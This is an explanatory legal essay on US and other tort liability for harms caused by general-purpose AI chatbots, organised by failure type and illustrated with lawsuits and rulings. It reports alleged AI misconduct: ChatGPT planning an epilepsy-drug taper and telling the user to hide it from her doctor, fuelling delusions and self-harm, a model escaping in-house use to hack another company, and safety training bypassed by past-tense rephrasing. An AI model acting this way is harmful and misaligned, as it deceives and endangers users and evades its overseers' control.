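# Liability for harms caused by general-purpose AI models, by type of failure

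## What must be shown before an AI company pays for a harm?

Liability law determines who pays when someone gets hurt. In the United States it is mostly tort law, which judges have developed case by case and which varies by state. Under tort law, an injured person sues whoever they hold responsible and asks a court for money. People can use general-purpose AI models for many purposes that the developer did not individually choose. Chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT, now face many lawsuits. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) covers those complaints and five more from private plaintiffs. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built protections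 for younger users and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policy.

Four parties can bear the cost of a harm. The developer trains the model, the deployer offers it in a product (OpenAI is both, for ChatGPT), and the user gives it instructions. The fourth party is the victim, who may be the user or a stranger. The victim bears the loss unless they can prove what the law requires.

What there is to prove depends partly on how the model failed. The failures fall into five types:

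- False output, meaning wrong advice to a user or a false statement about a person. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to put off care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.
- Manipulation, where the model's behaviour works on a user's emotions, beliefs or dependence to the user's harm. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* covers a suit alleging that the chatbot drove a man deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.
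- Help with misuse, where a user sets out to harm someone else and the model assists. One suit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI answers, in Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn.
- Unrequested action, a harmful act by an AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or code) that neither its developer nor its user asked for. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cites a model that a developer was running only in-house, which escaped and hacked into another company.
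- A mixture. A suit against OpenAI from December 2025 alleges, in outline, that ChatGPT confirmed a man's delusion that his mother was plotting against him, and that he then killed her.

### Negligence, step by step

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. In Ramakrishnan's reading of the law, it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. *Should Generative AI Have a Significant Effect on Questions of Liability*, Oh's essay on English law, lists five elements, all of which a plaintiff must prove: duty, breach, causation, foreseeability (English lawyers ask whether the damage was "too remote") and damage. The American list is the same in substance.

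In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy's website has a chatbot that runs on another company's model. A customer asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, gets a confident yes, takes both and suffers liver failure.

A plaintiff must first show that the company owed a duty of care, which is relatively easy when the harm is bodily injury. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that everyone owes a general duty of reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. The first major test for chatbots was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit in a Florida federal court over a minor's suicide. According to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), the judge reasoned that if the defendants knew of the risks and released the product anyway, as alleged, they had created a foreseeable danger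 that they could control, and so owed a duty to reduce it or protect others from it. The judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, where a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, and the parties agreed to settle before trial.

The duty is much narrower for emotional or financial harm. Ramakrishnan gives two examples: an AI sales agent defrauds a customer, and a chatbot talks to a child in a sexualised way and causes severe distress. Under existing doctrine, neither victim can recover damages for negligence, however careless the developer was.

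Breach is the failure to take care. Under California's standard instruction, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. Breaking a safety statute is strong evidence of breach, and so is falling short of the industry's own standards, but obeying every regulation usually does not shield a company from liability. The customer with liver failure has to show that the pharmacy or the developer did something wrong, such as skipping a test or ignoring earlier complaints. The bad answer is some evidence of carelessness, but it may not be enough for a court. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction alone.

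To prove causation, the customer must show that he would not have taken both medicines without the chatbot's answer, and that the chatbot would not have given that answer if the company had been careful. If the developer's fault was to skip a round of safety testing, he must show that the testing would have caught this error and that the developer would then have fixed it. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that this second link will often be very hard to prove because models are so opaque. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have relaxed this requirement before. When a company leaves out a warning, for instance, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded it. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* the court held that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain accident, and that accident happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it. This is a good reply,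 but the leniency mostly helps plaintiffs who already have strong evidence of breach.

Foreseeability limits liability. A company is usually not liable for an injury that nobody could have expected, or for one that came about through a third party's unforeseeable wrongdoing. Van der Merwe and colleagues call the concept "somewhat nebulous and pliable", since judges sometimes label an injury unforeseeable when they simply think liability would be unfair. They add that AI companies have publicly acknowledged the risk of serious misuse, which makes it harder for those companies to argue that they could not have foreseen it.

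Damage, the last element, means a loss of a kind the law compensates. Liver failure qualifies.

### Strict liability and the three product defects

Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for a harm whether or not it took reasonable care. One branch covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area or keeping wild animals. Courts consider how large the danger is, how far care can reduce it, how unusual the activity is and what good it does. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that training and releasing a very powerful model could conceivably qualify. But courts rarely add activities to this category, and they typically refuse to apply the rule to a manufacturer that no longer possesses the dangerous object, so a claim of this kind over a harm done by a released chatbot is unlikely to succeed.

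The other branch is product liability. Its main texts are the Restatements, summaries of the law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars. Courts don't have to follow them, but many do. Under the 1965 text, reprinted in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a seller pays for injuries from a defective and unreasonably dangerous product even if the seller "has exercised all possible care". The plaintiff need not prove carelessness, but must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* sorts defects into three categories in its 1998 volume on products, each with its own test.

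A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) gives the classic example of a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack in the glass. Courts can apply this test strictly. In *Ford v. Ledesma* (2007), a Texas driver blamed his crash on a rear axle that had come loose, and a jury awarded him $215,380. The state's supreme court ordered a new trial because nobody had asked the jury whether the part deviated from Ford's specifications. This category fits AI models badly because every copy of a model is the same, so a harmful answer rarely comes from one defective copy.

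A design defect is a danger in a product's blueprint. Under the 1998 text, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". Sharkey notes that few courts have adopted this demanding version, though most apply some kind of "risk-utility" test that weighs the design's benefits against its dangers. California's version favours plaintiffs because, once they show that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The jury considers how grave and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what its cost and drawbacks would have been. Some states still use an older test, under which a design is defective if the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect.

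A warning defect is a failure to give reasonable instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The pharmacy customer could argue that the chatbot should have told him to check with a pharmacist.

Much of strict product liability resembles negligence, because the tests for design and warnings depend on whether a risk was foreseeable and whether a reasonable company would have dealt with it. Product liability still differs from negligence in ways that matter in practice. The jury looks more at the finished product than at the company's conduct, the burden of proof may shift (as in California), and every commercial seller in the chain of distribution is potentially liable, including a retailer that had no part in the design.

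### Product or service?

Those advantages are available only if the thing that caused the harm is a product. The 1998 Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other items count if their distribution and use are "sufficiently analogous" to those of tangible property, but services do not. Bexis (2023) quotes the Restatement's official comments, which approve of courts that refused strict liability where the complaint was about information and not the physical object carrying it. A chatbot is intangible, resembles a service and delivers information, so a defendant can argue on each of these grounds that it is not a product.

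Courts have ruled differently on whether software is a product. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the software in a case under New Jersey law was not, the American Law Institute reports. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app is a product. A California trial judge held that social media platforms are not products but let the negligence claims against them proceed. *Garcia* treated the Character.AI app as a product so long as the defect arises from the app's design and not from the ideas or expressions in it, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025). In the Florida State University litigation, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT cannot be a product, "much less a defective one" in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. No state court has clearly resolved the question for software in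 general, according to Ramakrishnan. A Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products, according to JD Supra's *Emerging Legal Challenges*.

Under the distinction in *Garcia*, a victim of false output may have a harder time bringing a product claim than a victim of manipulation who can point to how the app works. A missing age check is clearly a design feature, but a wrong answer about two medicines looks much more like an idea or expression.

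Sharkey would have courts drop the tangibility test and ask whether a technology exposes society to grave and widespread harm, which AI does because of its scale. Ramakrishnan is less enthusiastic about the idea, partly because product liability covers only what a company sells or distributes. Unlike product liability, negligence also covers a model stolen from a poorly secured server, or one that does damage while its developer is using it in-house.

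### Dividing the bill

Suppose a jury values the pharmacy customer's injury at $1 million and assigns 20% of the fault to him for ignoring the leaflet in the box, 50% to the pharmacy and 30% to the developer. Comparative fault reduces his award by his own share, to $800,000. Under joint and several liability, he can collect the full $800,000 from either company. If he collects it from the developer, the developer must seek $500,000 from the pharmacy for its share, and loses that money if the pharmacy is bankrupt. In a state without joint and several liability, the developer owes only $300,000.

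Suppose instead that the chatbot belonged to a bank and its bad answer cost him $1 million in savings. This is pure economic loss, meaning lost money without injury to a person or damage to property, and he would usually recover nothing in negligence. As Oh explains, courts mainly worry that allowing such claims would let an indeterminate number of people claim an indeterminate amount.

### Two defences from federal law

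Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability as the publisher or speaker of information that another person provided. A Congressional Research Service briefing on generative AI examines the open question of whether this protection covers text that a model composes itself.

In the free-speech defence, the company argues that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech, so a court may not impose liability for it. A widow suing over the Florida State shooting has told the court that OpenAI cannot use the amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

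### A model with no single intended use

Much of this law assumes that a product has a particular purpose. A lawnmower maker can list the ways people use and misuse lawnmowers, and design and warn accordingly, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that the same model can write children's stories, draft legal documents, produce code and help decide whom to hire, and that each use carries different risks. Evaluators can test a model built for one task against known right answers, but a general-purpose model has no single task to test. They test its broad abilities instead, and the results are often poor predictors of how it will do on a particular job.

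Foreseeable misuse is hard to define for the same reason. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a crypto wallet and steal its contents. The developer foresaw that somebody would use the model to commit theft, but it could not have foreseen that this particular lesson would lead to this particular theft. Courts will have to choose a level of detail somewhere between the two, and that choice will decide many cases.

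Testing before release only partly narrows the gap. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes harmful requests that got past a model's safety training once researchers rephrased them in the past tense. It also cites a study in which models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

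"Reasonable alternative design" may be the hardest of the three to define. An automated process of trial and error, rather than a developer, sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A plaintiff can still sometimes point to a design choice, such as a standing instruction to please the user. Ramakrishnan argues that if the real complaint is that more testing would have exposed a hidden fault, asking jurors about alternative designs will mostly confuse them. A design that is safer for one person is also often worse for another. A model that refuses to discuss dangerous doses of a common medicine may protect a suicidal user, but it fails a parent who needs to know what dose is safe.

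The deployer is often in a different position. The pharmacy's chatbot has an intended use, and a court can ask whether it was fit for that use. The liability of the developer who supplied the underlying model is contested. Sharkey warns that a developer may be liable for supplying a defective component, as makers of physical parts are. Ramakrishnan stresses that, under the same law, courts have refused to hold the maker of a *sound* component liable for what somebody else built with it. The two positions are compatible, since both depend on whether the underlying model was defective, but the model's generality makes that hard to determine.

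Bengio and colleagues conclude that it remains uncertain whether existing liability law can deal adequately with harms from AI, for three reasons. Harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, especially when companies do not fully disclose how they manage risk. Responsibility is spread across developers, application builders, deployers and users. AI agents also increasingly work with less human oversight.

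The first reason is weaker than it sounds if Ramakrishnan is right that courts need not understand a model's inner workings, just as they don't need neuroscience to judge a careless driver. In car-design cases, courts look at the manufacturer's policies, its release decisions and the fatality rates of the product line. An AI developer has similar records, but they are mostly private, so an injured person will usually have to sue, and pay for lawyers and experts, before finding out whether they have a case.

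## When is a developer liable for what a model gets wrong?

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old woman in Seattle, had epilepsy and took 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day to prevent seizures. She died on or about February 12, 2026. In October her parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court. They allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from the drug and so contributed to her death, a claim that no court has tested.

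### Two suits over medical advice

According to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), Amazon had told Wan it was eliminating her job. She worried that her epilepsy drug, lamotrigine, was affecting her speech, and she wanted to be more fluent in interviews. Her parents say GPT-4o, the model she was using in ChatGPT, gave her a plan to taper her dose to zero in about 25 days, starting on January 16. Before her doctor's appointment on January 29, the chatbot allegedly advised her not to disclose the taper. She declined a blood test that would have measured her drug level, and the chatbot praised her for it.

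Her parents also allege that ChatGPT later sped up the reductions and told her that her seizures and other symptoms were part of recovery, according to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026). The New York Times reported that her chat logs showed her raising concerns about the taper at least 158 times. The chatbot only occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them. She relied on it heavily, averaging more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026).

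The parents bring eight claims, including negligence, product liability and wrongful death. Wrongful death lets close relatives sue for their own loss, but only if they prove that some other wrong caused the death. In the negligence claim, they mainly allege that OpenAI put engagement and user growth ahead of safeguards. They also argue that designing the taper was effectively practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They want compensation, punitive damages and a court order changing how ChatGPT handles medical advice.

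It is hard to say which part of the advice was wrong. According to EconoTimes's summary, the Food and Drug Administration's label for lamotrigine recommends stopping in stages over at least two weeks, cutting the dose by about half each week. OpenAI could argue that the original 25-day schedule was slower than that and so within the official range. The parents have a better argument about the circumstances. Wan was stopping the drug without a doctor's supervision and reported seizures as she did so, and the chatbot allegedly reassured her and told her to hide the plan from the person best placed to stop it.

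Causation will be contested too. The medical examiner gave the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. According to the parents' complaint, the lamotrigine level in her blood after death was 0.64 micrograms per millilitre, against a laboratory range of 3 to 14. That is good evidence that the taper had left her with little protection. But people who take their medicine also die this way, so experts will have to argue about how much the taper raised the risk. OpenAI might also say that Wan was partly to blame because she kept the taper from her doctor and refused the blood test, though if the allegations are true, she was following the advice of OpenAI's own product.

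OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. The company says it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, the day after she is thought to have died. This is a weak legal defence, because a court judges a product as it was when it did the harm. It may help the parents, who can cite newer models that OpenAI had already released as evidence that a safer design was feasible. California bars plaintiffs from using changes made after an injury to prove negligence, but its supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the bar does not apply to strict product liability.

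Scott Winters, the Florida pastor, sued OpenAI and Altman in the same court in July 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* describes his suit as reportedly the first to claim that a general-purpose chatbot gave harmful medical advice. But Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports an earlier suit by a family over drug advice that preceded a fatal overdose. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT's advice to Winters became more personal and less cautious over many months. In October 2024 he asked why his thigh went numb, and ChatGPT listed possible causes and told him to consult a healthcare provider. By the following spring, he says, these disclaimers were rarer, and the chatbot was drafting a three-step care plan for him. It later diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that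 control functions such as blood pressure.

In the summer of 2025, Winters was having dizzy spells. ChatGPT allegedly told him to stay in his recliner and limit his movement, and said the condition would count as serious only after eight to ten more episodes. On July 13 he asked about tenderness in his groin, and it answered that this was "not something dangerous". Hours later he had a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block the lungs. His doctors said his immobility had probably caused it.

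Winters' case is stronger than the Wans' in one respect, because he can connect a specific instruction (keep still) to a specific injury (clots). For the other half of his case, which is about delay, he must show that a doctor would have caught the problem in time. His lawyers can also use the early disclaimers, because if the same model gave the safer answer in October 2024, it is hard to argue that it was incapable of doing so.

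The lawyers plead strict product liability and negligence over both design and warnings. They add several less usual claims, including one against Altman personally, which alleges that he took over the safety work before GPT-4o's release and compressed months of testing into days so that OpenAI could launch a day before a rival. The lawyers ask the court to order hard-coded refusals for questions about diagnosis and treatment, and to pause OpenAI's consumer health products until independent auditors find them safe. MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him* quotes OpenAI's answer that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care.

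According to the complaint, more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT for medical advice, which makes reliance on its answers highly foreseeable. If the remedy were a blanket refusal to give such advice, users would lose many correct answers along with the dangerous ones. A jury weighing risk against utility in the design claim would have to consider both.

### Practising medicine without a licence

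A third suit, over mental health treatment, also accuses OpenAI of giving unlicensed medical advice, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. Governments enforce licensing laws mostly through prosecution and fines, so an injured person needs a separate legal basis to seek damages for a violation. Winters' lawyers use negligence per se, a doctrine that treats breaking a safety statute as carelessness.

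California's version applies when the defendant violated a statute, the violation caused the injury, the injury is of the kind the statute was meant to prevent, and the victim belongs to the group it was meant to protect. Tech Justice Law argues that if Winters meets all four conditions, OpenAI has to prove that it took due care. Winters would then not have to find out which decision about training or testing was careless, which is the part of a negligence case that depends most on a company's private records.

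He relies on two statutes. Section 2052 of the state's Business and Professions Code forbids practising medicine without a certificate. Section 4999.9 forbids AI systems to use terms or phrases implying that a licensed human is providing the care. The second fits his case poorly because, according to the complaint, it took effect around January 1, 2026, and his embolism was in July 2025. It would cover Wan's conversations about the taper, which began two weeks after that date, but someone would still have to identify words that implied a human licence-holder. Winters' lawyers cite ChatGPT's confident tone and its use of his medical history, but neither is obviously a "term, letter, or phrase".

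Section 2052 is broader, but it raises the question of when giving information becomes practising a profession. Publishing a medical encyclopaedia, for example, is not practising medicine. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that a man who published investment newsletters did not have to register as an investment adviser, because his advice was the same for every reader. Justice White, in a separate opinion, suggested a test under which someone practises a profession when they take a client's affairs personally in hand and purport to exercise judgment in light of that client's needs. Winters uploaded his X-rays and laboratory results and received a diagnosis and a plan made for him, which under White's test looks much more like practice than publishing.

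An old objection to this whole approach comes from *Brown v. Shyne* (1926). A patient said that treatment by a chiropractor, who was practising medicine without a licence, had paralysed her. New York's highest court held that the missing licence was no evidence of negligence, because only unskilled treatment could have hurt her, and she had to prove that separately. New York's legislature later reversed the rule by statute, but a court that followed it would require Winters to prove that the advice was bad.

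The standard for judging the advice would then matter a great deal. Matthew Bergman, one of his lawyers, says that if ChatGPT were a physician, it would be guilty of malpractice. A court that held the chatbot to a competent doctor's standard could find many wrong answers negligent without looking at how OpenAI built the model. That approach seems hard to justify under current law, because courts ask what a reasonable developer would have done. OpenAI's insistence that ChatGPT is not a doctor helps it resist the higher standard, but helps less against the licensing claim, which is based on ChatGPT not being a doctor.

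### Can a wrong answer be a product defect?

The leading American case on dangerous information is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1991. Two people used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. They ate what they had picked, became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, which had distributed the book in the United States but had neither written nor edited it.

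The plaintiffs lost. The court distinguished the physical book from the ideas in it and reasoned that product liability covers only the physical book, which had not caused the harm. It feared that making authors pay for every harmful error, even when they had been careful, would discourage people from sharing useful ideas. The negligence claim also failed, because a publisher has no duty to investigate the accuracy of what it publishes.

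The mushroom hunters' best precedents were about aeronautical charts. Jeppesen, a chart company, turns official data on airports into drawings that pilots use to land in poor visibility. Several courts had held these charts to be products. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), over a crash near Las Vegas, the chart's written figures were correct, but its drawings were defective because two views of the approach seemed to be at the same scale and were not. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), over a crash in Alaska, Jeppesen was liable even though the mistake was in the government's landing procedure, which the chart reproduced.

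The *Winter* court distinguished these cases rather than rejecting them. It called the charts highly technical tools, comparable to a compass, and said the mushroom guide was more like a book about how to use a compass. It also mentioned in passing that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be a product.

A chatbot's answer resembles both a book and a chart. As with a book, the reader has to understand ordinary sentences and decide what to do. Much of what chatbots produce, such as an explanation of epilepsy or a summary of a debate over a drug, is clearly like a book. A schedule of doses by date is closer to a chart, because its user follows the numbers without weighing ideas and can't easily check them as she lowers the dose. *Aetna* is also an interesting precedent for the Wans because, under it, the way information is presented can make it defective even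 if every figure is right. That is roughly their position if the 25-day schedule was acceptable in itself.

The reasoning in *Winter* also applies less strongly here, because the court wanted to protect authors from liability for their ideas, and a dosing schedule that a model composes for one person has no author. A chatbot developer such as OpenAI can't easily use Putnam's defence to negligence either, since Putnam published someone else's text and OpenAI built the system that wrote the answer.

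However, personalising an answer does not necessarily make a developer liable for it. In *Rosenberg v. Harwood* (2011), a Utah trial court held that Google owed no duty to a woman who was hit by a car after following Google Maps walking directions onto a highway, even though the route was computed for her request alone. If courts reason from that case, they will treat a chatbot as a large reference work that answers one question at a time. The European Union's new product liability directive draws a similar line to the one in *Winter*, covering software but not information as such.

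Plaintiffs can avoid these obstacles by challenging the system's design instead of the answer it gave. Winters' lawyers object to features that remembered his medical history, disclaimers that became rarer as the conversation went on, and the lack of any hard stop when a user describes an emergency. A company can change these design choices without anyone deciding which medical ideas are true. Under the distinction in *Garcia*, they are also what a court is most likely to accept as a product defect. Plaintiffs who can show only one bad answer, with no pattern or design feature behind it, will probably have to rely on negligence.

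### Negligent misrepresentation

Negligent misrepresentation is the branch of negligence that deals with false information. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* divides it into two rules, which apply to different kinds of harm.

Someone who carelessly gives false information is liable for physical injuries to a person who acts in reasonable reliance on it, and to third parties whom that action foreseeably endangers. They can be careless in checking the information or in how they communicate it. The information doesn't have to be part of a paid service, as long as the speaker gives it to further their own interests and should realise that somebody's safety may depend on it. The rule therefore seems to cover a free chatbot run for profit.

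A speaker is liable for financial loss only if they supplied the information in the course of business, or in a transaction in which they had a financial interest, to guide others in their own business transactions. The victim must also belong to a limited group whom the speaker meant to guide, or knew the recipient would guide, and must have lost money in the kind of transaction the speaker had in mind. An accountant who audits a company for one named lender is liable to that lender, but usually not to everyone who later reads the accounts.

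The law treats bodily injury and pure economic loss differently mainly because courts worry that claims for economic loss could be limitless. The same worry underlies the general rule on pure economic loss, and Benjamin Cardozo, then chief judge of New York's highest court, gave the classic statement of it in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a case about careless auditors. The number of bodily injuries is somewhat limited, because each victim has to swallow the pill or eat the mushroom. The law also places a higher moral value on life and health than on money. Finally, people who face a financial risk can often protect themselves by contract, but someone injured by a stranger has no chance to do so.

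California applied the generous rule in *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997). School officials had written warm letters of recommendation for an administrator and left out complaints of sexual misconduct against him. Another school hired him, and a student there said he molested her. The state's supreme court let her sue the officials, even though she had never read the letters, because the letters were misleading and created a foreseeable risk of physical injury.

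Negligent misrepresentation fits the two medical suits better than product liability. It explicitly covers advice, doesn't require a "product", and includes careless communication, such as stating an answer with too much confidence. The pharmacy customer could sue under it for his liver failure. The bank customer who lost his savings would fall under the narrower rule because his loss was financial.

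Wan's parents would still have to prove two things. Nobody at OpenAI wrote or read the messages about her taper, so her parents would have to show that the company was careless in how it trained, tested or monitored the model. They would also have to show that the reliance on ChatGPT was reasonable. OpenAI's statements that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care are relevant to that, and so is a chatbot's tendency to offer the very plan that the company tells people not to rely on.

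### Who was relying, and on whom?

Whether reliance is reasonable depends on who is asking and who appears to be answering. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at once and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online.

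In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether the text is on a fixed page or comes from a chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It also found that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the site against another, and awarded him C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

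Moffatt's loss was purely economic, but he could still recover it because he was a customer asking a business about its own prices before buying from it. The number of possible claimants was therefore small and known, and the business had the correct answer. The ruling binds no other court and concerns a deployer. The tribunal did not consider whether the supplier of the chatbot's technology should pay. Holding the airline liable was still sensible, because it knew its own refund policy and could have tested the chatbot against it. A model developer could hardly check its model against the refund policies of every company that might use it.

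Professionals who rely on a model's output bear more of the responsibility for its errors. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers for a passenger suing an airline over an injury filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, it answered yes. The federal judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. These two had also stood by the fake cases after the other side and the court questioned them.

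*Mata* concerned lawyers' duties and didn't decide what OpenAI owed anyone, but it suggests how a claim against OpenAI would go. A lawyer who could have looked up a citation in a minute would have trouble proving reasonable reliance, and a client harmed by the brief would have a much easier claim against the lawyer, for malpractice, than against OpenAI. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) uses the case as the model for situations in which an AI system proposes a plan and a human carries it out. Yao argues that courts should decide such cases by borrowing from professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation, with the conversation log as the main evidence of who was relying on whom.

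Yao puts legal authorities and diagnostic assessments in the same category, but the difference between their users seems to matter more than the similarity. The lawyers in *Mata* had the training and the duty to check the answer. Wan had neither, and the chatbot allegedly steered her away from the doctor who had both. A physician who asked ChatGPT for the same schedule and passed it on unchecked would be in the lawyers' position.

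A Chinese court has gone further than the American ones in saying how accurate a general chatbot has to be. In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about a university, and it gave him wrong information about one of the campuses. When he objected, it insisted that it was right, offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which hears online disputes. He sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan and lost. In January 2026 Chinese media reported the judgment as the country's first on an AI "hallucination", a falsehood that a model states confidently.

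The court first held that the chatbot's promise to pay was not binding, because an AI system is not a legal person and can't make a binding declaration, and nothing showed that the company had meant to let the chatbot make promises on its behalf. *Moffatt* was different because Air Canada had put its chatbot on its own website to answer questions about its own fares. The developer in Liang's case had offered a general model that would talk about anything, and no sensible user would take an offer of 100,000 yuan as company policy.

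The court treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, so Liang had to prove fault. It explained that strict liability suits products with a definite purpose and a feasible quality standard, and that a text generator answering open-ended questions has neither. Ordinary wrong answers also lack the high degree of danger that usually justifies strict liability.

The court then said that a developer has a strict duty to keep out content that the law prohibits, but no duty to guarantee that everything else is accurate, because current technology can't do that. A developer must also take the industry's usual measures to make answers more reliable and tell users clearly that the answers can be wrong, with more prominent warnings where mistakes could threaten someone's life or health or cost them a lot of money. This developer had shown warnings in several places and had used retrieval, in which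 the model looks up documents before it answers. Liang had not proved that the error caused him any loss.

These reasons are persuasive when a chatbot gets a campus wrong. They would help a developer much less if its chatbot had planned a drug withdrawal, because the court's standard requires more care there. Liang's loss was at most economic, so the judgment leaves open how a Chinese court would treat a bodily injury.

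### False statements about people

When a model generates a false statement about a person, the victim is often not the user. The usual claim is defamation, which requires a false statement of fact that damages the victim's reputation and is communicated to someone other than the victim. Defamation was a strict liability claim at common law, so a newspaper could lose even if it had checked the story carefully. The US Supreme Court replaced that rule with fault requirements that depend on who the victim is.

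Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials who sue for defamation must prove "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence. Actual malice means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, not that the speaker acted out of spite. The Court soon extended the rule to public figures such as celebrities. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), it let states use a lower standard for private people, usually negligence, because they have less access to the media to answer a falsehood and have not chosen public life. If the statement is on a matter of public concern, private people must still prove actual malice to get punitive damages or damages that the jury presumes without proof of loss.

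It is unclear how actual malice applies to a language model. A model has no knowledge in the sense the rule requires, and its engineers, who can have such knowledge, have never seen the false sentence it produced. Fault plausibly begins with notice. A developer that learns of a specific falsehood and lets its model keep repeating it has been at least reckless. General awareness that models make mistakes is much weaker evidence of fault, since it would apply to every false sentence a model produces.

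The first American case to reach judgment was *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia trial court decided in May 2025. Mark Walters hosts a radio show about gun rights. In 2023 Fred Riehl, the editor of a firearms news site, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT accurately summarized the parts of the complaint he pasted in, but when he gave it a link instead, it first responded that it couldn't open the page and then produced a summary in which the foundation accused Walters of embezzling its money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl soon established that the accusation was false and never published it.

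The judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three independent grounds. First, the output was not defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. ChatGPT had said that it couldn't read the link, OpenAI warned users about errors, and Riehl did not believe the output. Second, Walters had failed to prove fault. As a public figure, he had to prove actual malice and had no evidence of it. The judge held that he would have lost even under a negligence standard, because he had not shown what a reasonable developer would have done differently. Third, he admitted that he had suffered no actual loss, and he could not get presumed or punitive damages.

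The negligence part of the ruling matters most for later cases. Walters argued in effect that OpenAI was careless to release a model that it knew could invent facts. The judge answered that this would make every error a breach, which amounts to strict liability. The Hangzhou court reached the same conclusion, and it is right as far as it goes. But a plaintiff might still succeed with better evidence, such as proof that a known technique would have prevented the type of error and that competitors were using it. The reasonable-reader part of the ruling is narrower than it appears, because it relies heavily on the reader being a sceptical editor who had the real document in front of him. It would not protect a developer if a customer or an employer read the falsehood and believed it.

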